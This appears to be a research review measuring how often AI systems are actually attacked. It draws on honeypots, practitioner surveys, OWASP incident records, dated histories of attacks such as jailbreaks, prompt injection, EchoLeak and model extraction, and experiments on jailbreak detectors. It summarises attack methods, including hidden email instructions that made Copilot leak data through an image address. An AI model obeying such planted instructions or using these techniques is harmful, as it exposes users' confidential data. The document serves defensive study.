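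A decoy system, or honeypot, is a server with no legitimate users, so all traffic to it is at least unsolicited. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys that imitated Ollama, free software for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, and thousands of owners have left their servers open to the internet. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) imitated 14 services on one machine, including Ollama and the interfaces of commercial providers. Elzer and colleagues also cite figures from HIVE-AI, a decoy system by Yáñez and Tobón.

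| Study | Length | Requests | Source addresses | Requests per site per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elzer and colleagues, four decoys | 84 days | 290,887 | 2,793 | 866 |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | 8 weeks | 24,192 | 2,342 | 432 |
| HIVE-AI | 20 days | 16,682 | 1,229 | 834 |

The number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of all the requests Elzer and colleagues recorded, while the typical address sent two or three. The count also depends on how the decoy behaves. Two of the four decoys gave only fixed answers, and the other two could do simple sums and remember earlier requests. The simpler pair received more than twice as many requests from about the same number of addresses, apparently because automated programs kept retrying.

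Decoys can produce results quickly. Elzer and colleagues stopped recording on 20 September 2026 and wrote up the results before the end of the month. Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded from May to July and published in the autumn. Both took much less time than the 21 months between the evasive phishing pages of July 2022 and the preprint that reported tests of them on people.

### How much of the traffic was aimed at the model

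In the study by Elzer and colleagues, 79% of requests were only queries about which models or software version the server had. Another 1% were attempts to download, create or delete models. The remaining 19%, or 56,063 requests, contained input for the model to process, but more than half of these were simple sums, probably sent to check that the model worked.

Attacks on the model make up 1.5% of the traffic on a generous count. This includes 4,148 prompts asking about the model or the system around it, 138 attempts to recover earlier conversations and 19 requests for forbidden content, such as a drug recipe. Some of the 4,148 prompts sought hidden instructions or passwords, but many merely asked which model was answering. Excluding all 4,148 leaves 157 requests, or about one in 1,850.

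Whoever sent much of the rest more likely wanted free computing. About 9,600 prompts named models that Ollama would have run on a cloud service at the server owner's expense. Others were attempts to install cryptocurrency mining programs. Part of the traffic was probably harmless, since researchers also scan the internet for open servers.

Other attackers used ordinary software flaws. Hammouchi and Lenzini received 601 requests, from three addresses, that tried to run a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The requests abused a feature of LiteLLM, software that connects applications to models. The feature starts a program to test whether a tool works. The server would have returned the stolen keys in its normal reply, so a defender watching only for suspicious outgoing connections would have missed the theft. A second version arrived three days after the first and could search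 more cloud systems. The attack didn't involve the language model, so a prompt detector wouldn't have stopped it.

A few attackers wanted to alter the model for later users. Elzer and colleagues recorded 27 requests meant to add a demand for a bitcoin donation to a model's instructions or messages. Five other requests were meant to create a character called Drakonchik that would recruit students for a supposed research institute.

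### What decoys can't observe

Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection, but their decoys didn't read web pages or email, so nobody could have attacked them that way. Finding such attacks would require a decoy agent that reads outside material and appears able to act on it. A decoy imitating Ollama also attracts people who are looking for Ollama, while attackers who want a particular company's data have little reason to visit an unknown server.

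Hammouchi and Lenzini planted fake access keys to see who would steal and use them, but nobody used one. They explain that a passive decoy records this kind of abuse only once its keys are in circulation. The result therefore doesn't show that criminals ignore stolen keys, and Google has found such keys in use.

Attackers can also recognise a decoy. Neither study put a real model behind its decoys. Hammouchi and Lenzini decided against it partly because of the cost and partly because they didn't want to give attackers a working model to abuse. Their system chooses from prepared answers, so a question that requires reasoning exposes it. A user attempting a jailbreak over many messages would probably notice and leave, and the decoy would record only the harmless opening messages.

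AI agents may make decoys easier to recognise. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI attacker identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its prompt described what to look for, and in 19% without that help. Elzer and colleagues have published their decoy's code, so other researchers can run it, but attackers can also study it. As more attackers learn to check for decoys, the traffic that decoys record will come increasingly from those who don't, which may make attackers look less skilled than they are.

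## Surveys of practitioners and the attacks that go unreported

Provider logs, web scans and decoys record attacks only where somebody is monitoring. A survey can reach companies that publish nothing about their models. Researchers can ask these companies whether anyone has attacked their models and how exposed the models are, which affects how many attacks they should expect to find.

### How much access outsiders have

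Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked directly with AI models or the data for them. They recruited participants through social media, Slack groups and personal contacts, and left out people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT. About half of the participants had models in production. A third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and 28% at companies with more than 1,000.

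The survey asked what outsiders could see, change or send. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the access that academic papers assume for six kinds of attack. The table separates evasion by attackers who have a copy of the model from evasion by those who don't.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Participants whose systems allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning: spoiling a model through its training data | Training data | 6.6% |
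| Backdoor: training a model to react to a secret pattern | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion with a copy of the model | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without a copy | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference: finding out whether a record was in the training data | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference: working out a property of the training data | The model | 4.8% |

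Every attack was therefore possible against somebody's system, which is the survey's first main finding. But the attacks that need a copy of the model were possible against very few systems; the 4.1% figure represents about eleven people. This is another reason to doubt that gradients matter much to real attackers, unless they first build a substitute model.

These percentages slightly understate exposure because they include people who skipped a question as if they gave no access. The most common arrangement, letting outsiders send inputs and see outputs, applied to 32.8% of all participants but to about 44% of those who answered all four questions about access.

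### Whether research is too generous to attackers

The other main finding is that attacks in papers often rely on more access than real systems allow. Grosse and colleagues used two earlier reviews to find how many queries published attacks need, and asked participants how many their systems allowed.

| Queries | Participants who allow this many | Evasion papers that need this many | Extraction papers that need this many |
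|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

In eight of the eleven evasion papers, the attack needs between 100 and 1,000 queries. Fewer than one participant in twenty set a limit in that range, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on any system with a higher limit or none, so it could reach at least 24% of the sample. An attack that needs fewer than 100 queries could reach between 29% and 44%.

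An attacker may also get around a limit by using many accounts, as in the extraction campaigns that Anthropic reported. However, Grosse and colleagues point out that a company without a limit can easily add one, so the 15.6% could shrink quickly.

Researchers and practitioners also use different data. Just over half of the participants worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 values, such as the fields of a loan application. Most of the security papers that Apruzzese and colleagues counted used images, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker who can change only a few fields has much less room to hide an alteration.

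Grosse and colleagues suggest that limited access may help explain why so few attacks on AI are known. That was plausible for the systems they asked about, but it is less so for chatbots and assistants that read email, which are designed to accept text from outside. The survey hardly covers these, and companies have adopted many more of them since 2023.

Grosse and colleagues put the sample's margin of error at about 6 percentage points, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and people who answer a post in a Slack group are not chosen at random. Participants could also report only the access they knew about, so real exposure may be higher, for example if a forgotten test server still answers queries.

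### Asking people whether anyone has attacked them

The 2023 questionnaire also asked participants whether they had encountered an attack, but the published results don't include the answers. Another question asked how likely they were to notice one, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50, with half between about 25 and 75, and Grosse and colleagues considered them too uninformative to analyse. Many participants may not have known the answer.

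*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an earlier survey by Grosse and others, published what it called the first estimate of attacks that the media had not covered. It found that evasion and poisoning occur in practice, though less often than ordinary security incidents. It also cites interviews with 15 practitioners, which found rudimentary attacks, and a study of 83 practitioners, which found little awareness of security.

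That low awareness makes a "no" hard to interpret, because a company that has never looked for evasion will truthfully answer that it knows of none. The survey also dates from July 2022, before ChatGPT, so it can't show how common prompt injection has become.

A survey can also ask victims whether they told anyone about the attack. Suppose 300 companies answer a confidential survey, 30 have noticed an attack, and three of those made it public. Multiplying the number of publicly recorded attacks by about ten would then give an estimate of how many attacks victims noticed. The multiplier would be very uncertain because it is based on only three public cases, but it would be better than a guess. The estimate would still exclude attacks that nobody noticed.

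### OWASP's vote and its incident records

OWASP (2026), the non-profit security organisation, published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August, ranking the main security risks of software built on language models. Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. For this one, the project also checked the practitioners' vote against records of past incidents.

According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to read them. Of those records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort.

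Prompt injection ranked first in the 2026 OWASP LLM Top 10, as it had in the two previous editions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would not have made the top ten on the number of incidents alone. The vote could outweigh the incident records because it remained the main basis of the ranking, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti. If, for example, the vote counted for three quarters of a score and the records for one quarter, a risk with 100 points from voters and 10 from the records would score 77.5. A risk with 70 points from voters and 95 from the records would rank below it, with 76.25.

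The vote and the records may both be right, because they measure different things. A practitioner who ranks prompt injection first may be thinking of the damage it could do next year or how hard it is to fix. Voters may also overrate the risks they work on every day, and companies that sell protection for AI systems sponsor the project. But the records don't simply count attacks either, since those from vulnerability databases describe flaws that attackers may never have used. Such databases also suit ordinary software errors better than prompt injection.

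OWASP describes its records as "real-world AI security incidents", but people use the word "incident" loosely. The open dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, for example, includes real attacks, disclosed flaws, researchers' demonstrations, the findings of hired testers and an entry for each test in a tool that scans models for weaknesses. Each entry has a category, so users can pick out the real attacks. OWASP may have applied a stricter definition, but without a similar breakdown, readers can't assume that its thousands of records are thousands of attacks.

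### One low count, several explanations

An attack has to pass several stages before it appears in a public database under the right name:

public count = attempts × share that succeed × share noticed × share made public × share filed under prompt injection

An incident database can show the same count for two industries that suffered very different numbers of attacks. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts on one industry. Of these, 200 succeed, the victims notice 50 and make ten public, and the database files one of the ten under prompt injection. In another industry, attackers make 20 attempts, of which ten succeed. The victims notice five and make two public, and the database also files one under prompt injection.

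In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP explains that teams work hard to stop injection attacks from succeeding, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The count therefore understates the risk. Experienced teams spend a lot of money on containing it, and a low count doesn't show that they could safely stop.

OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go. Following this advice could leave more attacks unreported. If a planted instruction takes over an assistant that can't send email, the attack has succeeded against the model but done no harm, so people may not bother to report it.

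The explanation has two problems. First, it applies to experienced teams, but many companies run chatbots without one. Attackers should often succeed against those companies, and some of the cases should become public. Second, companies also work hard to prevent leaks of confidential data, yet sensitive information disclosure, second on OWASP's list, ranks high in both the vote and the records. Strong defence alone therefore doesn't explain why the other risk is nearly absent from the records.

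The count could also be low because there have been few successful attacks. Google's search of the public web found mostly pranks and crude attempts, and the models that Khodayari and colleagues tested rarely obeyed planted instructions. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* also supports this explanation, though for older kinds of model. However, web scans don't cover email or private documents, where an attacker targeting a particular victim would probably plant instructions.

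### Attacks nobody notices, and attacks nobody mentions

Poor detection would also keep the count low. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that existing incident-response procedures largely don't cover manipulated inputs and model theft, and that there is no clear way to detect these attacks or trace who was responsible. This is the judgement of people who want more research on the subject, not a measurement. Still, a successful injection can leave little to notice. In the invented CV case, the employer sees a ranked list of applicants that looks like any other.

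Companies that notice an attack may keep quiet to protect their reputation, or because they have fixed the problem and see no reason to mention it. Legal reporting duties cover few of these attacks. Most entries in public databases therefore depend on someone outside the company finding out. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' policies on reported flaws, notes that journalists, users and researchers submit the incidents in the AI Incident Database. These people would probably never hear of an attack that a company discovers in its own logs and fixes the same day.

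### Filing an attack under its harm

Some prompt injections may already be in the records under another name. Suppose hidden text in an email makes an assistant forward its owner's mailbox to a stranger. Three of OWASP's ten risks describe this event. Prompt injection was the cause, sensitive information disclosure was the harm, and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs) made it possible, because the assistant had permission to send email without asking. If a classifier has to choose one, the choice depends on what the report emphasises, and a news story would probably emphasise the leak.

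The pattern of agreement in OWASP's results fits this explanation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that votes and records correspond closely for sensitive information disclosure. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in OWASP's announcement that they agree most clearly on excessive agency. Misinformation, seventh on the list, is among the top risks by number of incidents. These three risks are named for what went wrong or what made it possible, which a victim can usually see, whereas prompt injection is named for what the attacker did, which a victim may never learn.

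An older count of deliberate AI incidents depended heavily on how incidents were labelled. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that on 27 September 2022, the AI Incident Database marked only four incidents as deliberate or expected. One was clearly malicious tampering with training data. The others were a stock market crash that may have been unintentional, an incident that involved no AI, and a fake video made to warn people about fake videos. None was clearly an attack on a model in use. But the label comes from the CSET taxonomy, which annotators had applied to only part of the database, so the number of deliberate incidents may have been far higher.

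### Data that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations are probably true at once, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Strong defence | Many blocked attempts at well-defended companies and many successes at poorly defended ones |
| Few successful attacks | Few successes even at poorly defended companies, after a thorough search of their logs |
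| Poor detection | Successful attacks that turn up when someone searches old logs with a better detector |
| Non-disclosure | Many more cases in confidential records, such as those of insurers, than in public ones |
| Filing by harm | Many prompt injections among records filed under leaks or excessive agency |

The last of these would be the easiest to check, because the records already exist. Two people could read a random sample of 400 of OWASP's 6,639 sorted records and note the cause of each incident. If 40 were prompt injections, the share in the whole collection would be about 10%, give or take three percentage points, or roughly 460 to 860 records. In related work, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* matched incidents from the AI Incident Database to a list of AI vulnerabilities and linked 320 of the incidents to 47 AI companies. The 1,075 records that OWASP's classifiers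 couldn't sort would also need attention, since a report of an attack nobody understood is likely to lack detail.

Testing OWASP's own explanation requires access to company logs. Companies would have to count blocked attempts as well as successes, and use the same definition of an attempt, because one attacker's script can produce 5,000 blocked messages in a night. Any comparison of companies with strong and weak defences would also have to account for some companies, such as banks, attracting more attackers than others. It would be fairer to compare one company's logs from before and after it installed a new defence. If successful attacks fell sharply while attempts stayed level, the defence probably caused the drop. If hardly any attacks had succeeded before the change, strong defence can't be the reason the public count is so low.

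## Dated histories of six attacks

Few companies share their logs, so anyone testing whether research trails real attacks has to rely on attacks with a good public record. The six covered here range from spammers padding their messages in 2002 to a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant in 2025. The lags below are in months of 30.4 days, and a negative lag means the paper came before the attack.

### Extra words in spam

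A statistical spam filter learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The most popular type, naive Bayes, turns this into a score:

score = log(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + sum over all words of log(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

The filter blocks a message whose score exceeds a threshold. With natural logarithms, a word that is 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds about 3 to the score. A spammer can cancel that by adding ten words that are each 1.35 times as common in legitimate mail, because each subtracts about 0.3.

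By January 2003, spammers were padding their messages with unrelated text. In *The Spammer's Compendium*, a talk given on 17 January, Graham-Cumming (2003) showed examples he had collected while writing POPFile, a free spam filter. Some spammers had added random words in white text on a white background, and one had put a passage about farm rents in a mortgage advertisement. Another had included a news report that mentioned a United Nations resolution of 8 November 2002, so that message was at most ten weeks old at the time of the talk. POPFile already ignored some of this padding.

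It is less clear that the padding was aimed at statistical filters. The programmer Paul Graham, who had made such filters popular, wrote in August 2003 that he had started seeing spam designed to fool them only "a couple months" earlier (*So Far, So Good*). In a January 2004 news story reposted on the mailing list Information Security News, Steve Linford of the anti-spam group Spamhaus called the random words "hash busters". They make each copy of a message different, which defeats older filters that look for exact copies of known spam.

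The first paper was a technical report dated 25 March 2004, *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* by Stern, Mason and Shepherd. It came 14 months after the talk and about nine months after Graham began to see such spam. It partly covered what happens when a filter is retrained on padded spam. Wittel and Wu tested only evasion in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, which they presented at a conference that July. They described earlier work on defences as mostly a reaction to spammers' tactics.

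Wittel and Wu added words to one short spam message, making 1,000 versions for each number of words added. The filter SpamBayes accepted 943 of the versions with 100 common English words as legitimate. It accepted none of those with 100 random dictionary words, though it was unsure about most of them. Another filter, CRM114, caught every version. In September, Montanaro (2004) asked on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list why the filter had done so badly. Eight days later, Meyer (2004) reported there that he had repeated the test. His filter accepted 319 messages with 50 common words added, compared with none in the paper, but it had also been less certain about the original message.

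In 2005, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek) described adding legitimate-looking words as one of spammers' most common techniques. Random words had become counterproductive because so much spam contained them, but adding 150 or fewer carefully chosen words still got half of the blocked spam past either of two filters. An attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30 words.

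Researchers were therefore behind spammers on crude padding but probably ahead of them on the version that uses test messages. Graham-Cumming demonstrated a form of that version in January 2004, after sending 10,000 messages to one user, and considered it impractical. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) he was still urging researchers to find working attacks before spammers did.

### Jailbreaks after the release of ChatGPT

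OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users were posting jailbreaks within days. The first "Do Anything Now" prompt appeared on Reddit in mid-December. Kang and colleagues posted a preprint, *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, on 11 February 2023, a little over two months after the release. It describes ways to get round OpenAI's restrictions, including splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and having the model join them.

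The lag is longer when measured to other papers. Shen and colleagues posted their collection of jailbreaks in August 2023, about eight months after the release. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt presented *Jailbroken*, a peer-reviewed analysis of why jailbreaks work, in December 2023, a year after users had begun posting them.

Under a broader definition, the first paper on jailbreaks could be *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, which researchers at Anthropic published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. It describes nearly 39,000 attempts by paid testers to get harmful answers from language models. Users did invent and spread particular prompts before researchers studied them, but researchers already knew that people could prompt a model to break its rules.

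### Direct prompt injection

Early applications built on OpenAI's GPT-3 joined the developer's instructions and the user's text into a single prompt, which left them open to direct injection. Several people published this discovery within days of each other:

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 May | The security company Preamble reports the weakness privately to OpenAI |
| 5 September | Preamble's staff and a co-author at Tufts University post a preprint |
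| 11 September | Riley Goodside posts examples on Twitter |
| 12 September | Simon Willison proposes the name "prompt injection" |
| 15 September | Users attack a recruitment company's Twitter bot |
| 22 September | Preamble makes its May report public |
| 17 November | Perez and Ribeiro post a second preprint |

The May date comes from Preamble's own account, *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, which reproduces the company's first email to OpenAI and says OpenAI acknowledged it within 30 minutes. The preprint, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), makes this account more credible because it came out six days before Goodside's posts. OpenAI therefore knew of the weakness four months before the public did.

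The Twitter bot, which replied to posts about remote work, was the first clearly dated target in real use. Willison (2022) collected examples of the attacks in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. One user got the bot to reveal its instructions, and another got it to threaten the US president. The preprint preceded these attacks by ten days, a lag of −0.3 months. That lead is too small to mean much, because companies had been building on GPT-3 since 2020 and a single unrecorded attack from before September 2022 would reverse the order.

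The AI Incident Database lists the Branch preprint among its reports on the hijacked Twitter bot, although the preprint is older than the incident. This could mislead someone trying to measure this lag.

Later papers appeared after very different delays. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) appeared as a preprint two months after the attacks on the bot and was accepted for a workshop that December. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) describes a 2022 study of defences for GPT-3, but didn't appear as a preprint until 15 September 2025, exactly three years after those attacks. According to its abstract, the models it tested are now obsolete.

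### Does prompt injection date from 2013?

Help Net Security's article *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* says that research traces prompt injection back much further, to 2013. The article covers *Prompt Injections* (2026), a report by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit organisation that advises state and local governments. The article doesn't name the research, and neither the report's summary nor the Center's press release mentions the date.

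The most likely source of the date is that year's work on adversarial examples, which included Szegedy and colleagues' work on images and Biggio and colleagues' work on evading classifiers. Someone who regards prompt injection as a kind of adversarial input could trace it back to these papers. The date could also be a typing error for 2023, the year of the first paper on indirect prompt injection. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

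*Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) dates the first identification of prompt injection to 2022, which agrees with the documents from that year. A date of 2013 is too early because developers were not yet building applications by writing instructions to a language model, so attackers had none to override. Spammers hid white-on-white text from human readers much earlier, but they were trying to shift a filter's word counts.

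Misdating the first paper to December 2013 would distort a study of lags by lengthening research's lead from ten days to almost nine years.

### Indirect prompt injection

Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot, which could read web pages, on 7 February 2023. Sixteen days later, Greshake and colleagues posted *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), the preprint that introduced indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's chatbot, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. They also predicted data theft and self-spreading attacks, in which a hijacked assistant passes the injected text on to others.

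The length of research's lead depends on what counts as use:

- **A harmless trick.** In March 2023, Mark Riedl, a professor of computer science, added hidden text to his own web page that made Bing call him an expert on time travel. The preprint was one month ahead of this.
- **Text planted by people outside research.** In August 2024, the security company Kaspersky published examples it had found online, including hidden instructions in CVs. The preprint was 18 months ahead.
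- **A determined scam.** Unit 42 first reported the advertisement for "military" glasses in December 2025, about 34 months after the preprint.

Riedl's trick was a researcher's demonstration, so the second date fits the definition of first use better. Some of the planted text was probably older than Kaspersky's article, so the lead was at most 18 months. There would be no lead only if someone had planted such text before the preprint, when few products used a language model to read web pages.

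### Model extraction

Research on extraction grew out of work on spam. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied how an attacker could learn about a classifier by querying it. They considered it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that the attacker knew the classifier perfectly. Their attacker only wanted an easy way past the filter, so did not need a complete copy of it.

Tramèr and colleagues copied whole models in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, which they presented in August 2016. Their targets included models hosted by Amazon and by BigML, another company that sold machine learning as a service. The simplest case is logistic regression, a model that gives a probability p for an input x with d features:

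log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker chooses x and sees p, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and the constant b. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them. A model with ten features takes 11 queries. If the service returns only "yes" or "no", the attacker needs many more. This method can't solve for the weights of a large language model.

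Tramèr and colleagues posted their preprint in September 2016, a month after the conference. The first prominent accusation against a competitor came 100 months after the preprint, in January 2025, when OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Google and Anthropic published figures for individual campaigns in February 2026, 113 months after the preprint.

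Research on copying models predates the known cases. That would change only if someone found a case from before August 2016, or from before 2005 if Lowd and Meek's paper counts.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The instructions were worded as if they were meant for the employee, so Microsoft's injection detector missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions. It put confidential information into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sent that address to the attacker when it loaded the image, without the employee clicking on anything.

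Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May, about four months later. Both companies made the flaw public on 11 June, about a month after the fix, and it received a CVE record, CVE-2025-32711, the same day. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers.

An academic paper on EchoLeak appeared as a preprint in September 2025, three months after the announcement. It came later than Aim's own report, but no attacker is known to have exploited EchoLeak. Greshake and colleagues had described the general technique 23 months before Aim contacted Microsoft.

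### The dates side by side

In this table, "by" marks the earliest known trace of something that may be older. The observation row includes private reports to a provider.

| Date | Words in spam | Jailbreaks | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Extraction | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | by Jan 2003 | Dec 2022 | by Sep 2022 | by Aug 2024 | by Jan 2025 (alleged) | none known |
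| First observation | by Jan 2003 | Dec 2022 | May 2022 | by Feb 2023 | unknown | Jan 2025 |
| First public report | Jan 2003 | Dec 2022 | Sep 2022 | Feb 2023 | Aug 2016 | Jun 2025 |
| Detector update | by Jan 2003 (partial) | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | May 2025 |
| First paper: preprint | Mar 2004 | Feb 2023 | Sep 2022 | Feb 2023 | Sep 2016 | Sep 2025 |
| First paper: reviewed | Jul 2004 | by Dec 2023 | Dec 2022 | Nov 2023 | Aug 2016 | Nov 2025 |
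| Catalogue entry | no specific entry | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 2021 | Jun 2025 (CVE) |

The ATLAS entries for jailbreaks and both forms of prompt injection have creation dates in October 2023, when MITRE published an update. ATLAS has included model extraction since 2021. The lag below is calculated using June of that year, the month of the first update MITRE lists. ATLAS covers padded spam only under evasion in general.

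| Attack | First use to preprint | First use to reviewed paper | First public report to catalogue entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in spam | +14 | +18 | – |
| Jailbreaks | +2 | +12 | +11 |
| Direct injection | −0.3 | +3 | +14 |
| Indirect injection | −18 | −8 | +8 |
| Extraction | −101 | −102 | +58 |
| EchoLeak | – | – | 0 |

The figures in the last column can be calculated without knowing when attackers started. ATLAS took between 8 and 14 months to add the three attacks on language models, while the CVE record for EchoLeak came out on the day of the announcement. Microsoft had known about EchoLeak for months and could prepare the record in advance. The delay for extraction was 58 months, partly because ATLAS didn't exist until 2020.

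The row for detector updates has the most gaps. Providers don't usually announce when they start to detect a technique, and for jailbreaks and prompt injection they have made many partial fixes rather than a single fix. The lag from first use to a working defence, which matters most to a defender, is therefore unknown for four of the six attacks.

### Does research trail attacks?

The claim that research lags behind attacks is right for padded spam and for the jailbreaks that followed ChatGPT, although two months is a short delay for research. For direct prompt injection, the timing is too close to decide, but research was late if only peer-reviewed papers count. The claim is wrong for indirect injection and extraction, based on the public record. EchoLeak doesn't support it either, because the flaw was fixed before any known attack.

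These attacks only partly fit one possible pattern, in which ordinary users discover cheap attacks that need only text and researchers discover expensive ones. Padded spam, jailbreaks and extraction fit it, as do the gradient-based attacks that researchers studied for years before any known criminal use. But indirect injection is also cheap and needs only text, and researchers described it first. Preamble's testers found direct injection at least four months before the first dated attack. Extraction isn't always expensive. In March 2023, Stanford researchers paid less than $500 for 52,000 training examples from an OpenAI model.

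The attacker's opportunity and reward may explain the order better. Spammers had a reason to pad their messages once many people used statistical filters, and Wittel and Wu expected them to adopt a new method only if the gain seemed worth the effort. A very large number of people could try to jailbreak ChatGPT and see at once whether a prompt had worked. Someone who planted text on a web page in February 2023 had few AI assistants to target and usually couldn't see the result. If so, researchers come first when they study a product before many people use it or before attackers can profit from it. But this explanation was devised to fit these cases, so they can't be used to test it.

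Six cases are enough to refute the claim that research always trails attacks, since one clear counterexample would do, but they can't show how often it does. Even in a random sample, finding that research trailed the attack in two cases out of six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 78%. These cases were chosen because they are well documented, which favours attacks that researchers or security companies wrote about early. They also overlap, since EchoLeak is an example of indirect prompt injection.

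A better test would be to draw perhaps 50 techniques at random from ATLAS, fix the definitions, and only then look up the dates of the first paper and the first attack for each. The draw should include techniques that MITRE rates only "feasible" or "demonstrated", because leaving them out would exclude many attacks that researchers have described but nobody has yet been seen to use.

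## Experiments on detectors trained on old or narrow attack data

Records of real attacks rarely show how much protection defenders lost while they waited for news of the attack. Researchers can make a rough estimate by training a detector on attacks from one period or source and testing it on attacks from another. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is later used on.

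These experiments measure a detector's recall, which is the share of real attacks it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Most detectors give each input a score and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both numbers, so recall means little without the false positive rate.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) compiled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and then tried three ways of running it for the rest of the period.

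| Retraining after the first month | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The detector that was not retrained slowly got worse. By the last month, its recall at the stricter setting was 94.5%, or 55 missed jailbreaks in every 1,000, compared with three for a retrained detector.

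In the third method, the current detector labels each week's prompts as hostile or harmless, so nobody has to read them. The researchers treat those labels as correct and train a new detector on everything collected so far. This worked because jailbreaks changed gradually. New ones were similar enough to earlier ones for the current detector to recognise them, and training on them helped the next detector recognise later ones.

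The method needs enough correctly labelled data to start with. When the detector began with one week of such data instead of a month, it could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, weekly retraining on its own labels gave a recall of 97.3%, compared with 99.8% for correct labels. With monthly retraining, recall was 95.6%, almost the same as with no retraining. Retraining only on the prompts the detector was least sure about, to save money, gave slightly lower recall than not retraining.

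After a full month of initial training, however, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining in the final month. For these jailbreaks, a delay of a few weeks caused no measurable loss, but a nine-month delay reduced recall by about five percentage points.

### When the attack is of a new type

The same detector did far worse on attacks unlike any in its training data. Piet and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks from two automated methods, AutoDAN and GCG, which search for text that makes a model comply. The detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that got a harmful answer and 14% of the GCG prompts that did.

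Retraining a detector on its own labels is unlikely to help it catch the new attacks it misses. It labels those attacks harmless, and the retrained detector learns the same mistake.

Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that looks for the effect of a jailbreak instead of its wording. It takes each prompt that got a harmful answer and separates the suspected trick from the forbidden request. It then combines the trick with ten other forbidden requests and sends the new prompts to a small model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak. The system caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts.

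The second system was less accurate than the retrained detector on the 2023 jailbreaks, and it can only act after a model has given a harmful answer. But it gives defenders examples of new attacks from their own traffic, so they don't have to wait for others to report them.

### How closely the test resembles real use

About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated uses. Piet and colleagues took archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them, and drew ten prompts for each day. Prompts that were popular or quickly gaining votes were more likely to be chosen. The site supplied only 76 distinct jailbreaks, so each appears an average of about 39 times, each time with a different forbidden request. The test therefore partly measures how well a detector recognises repeated text.

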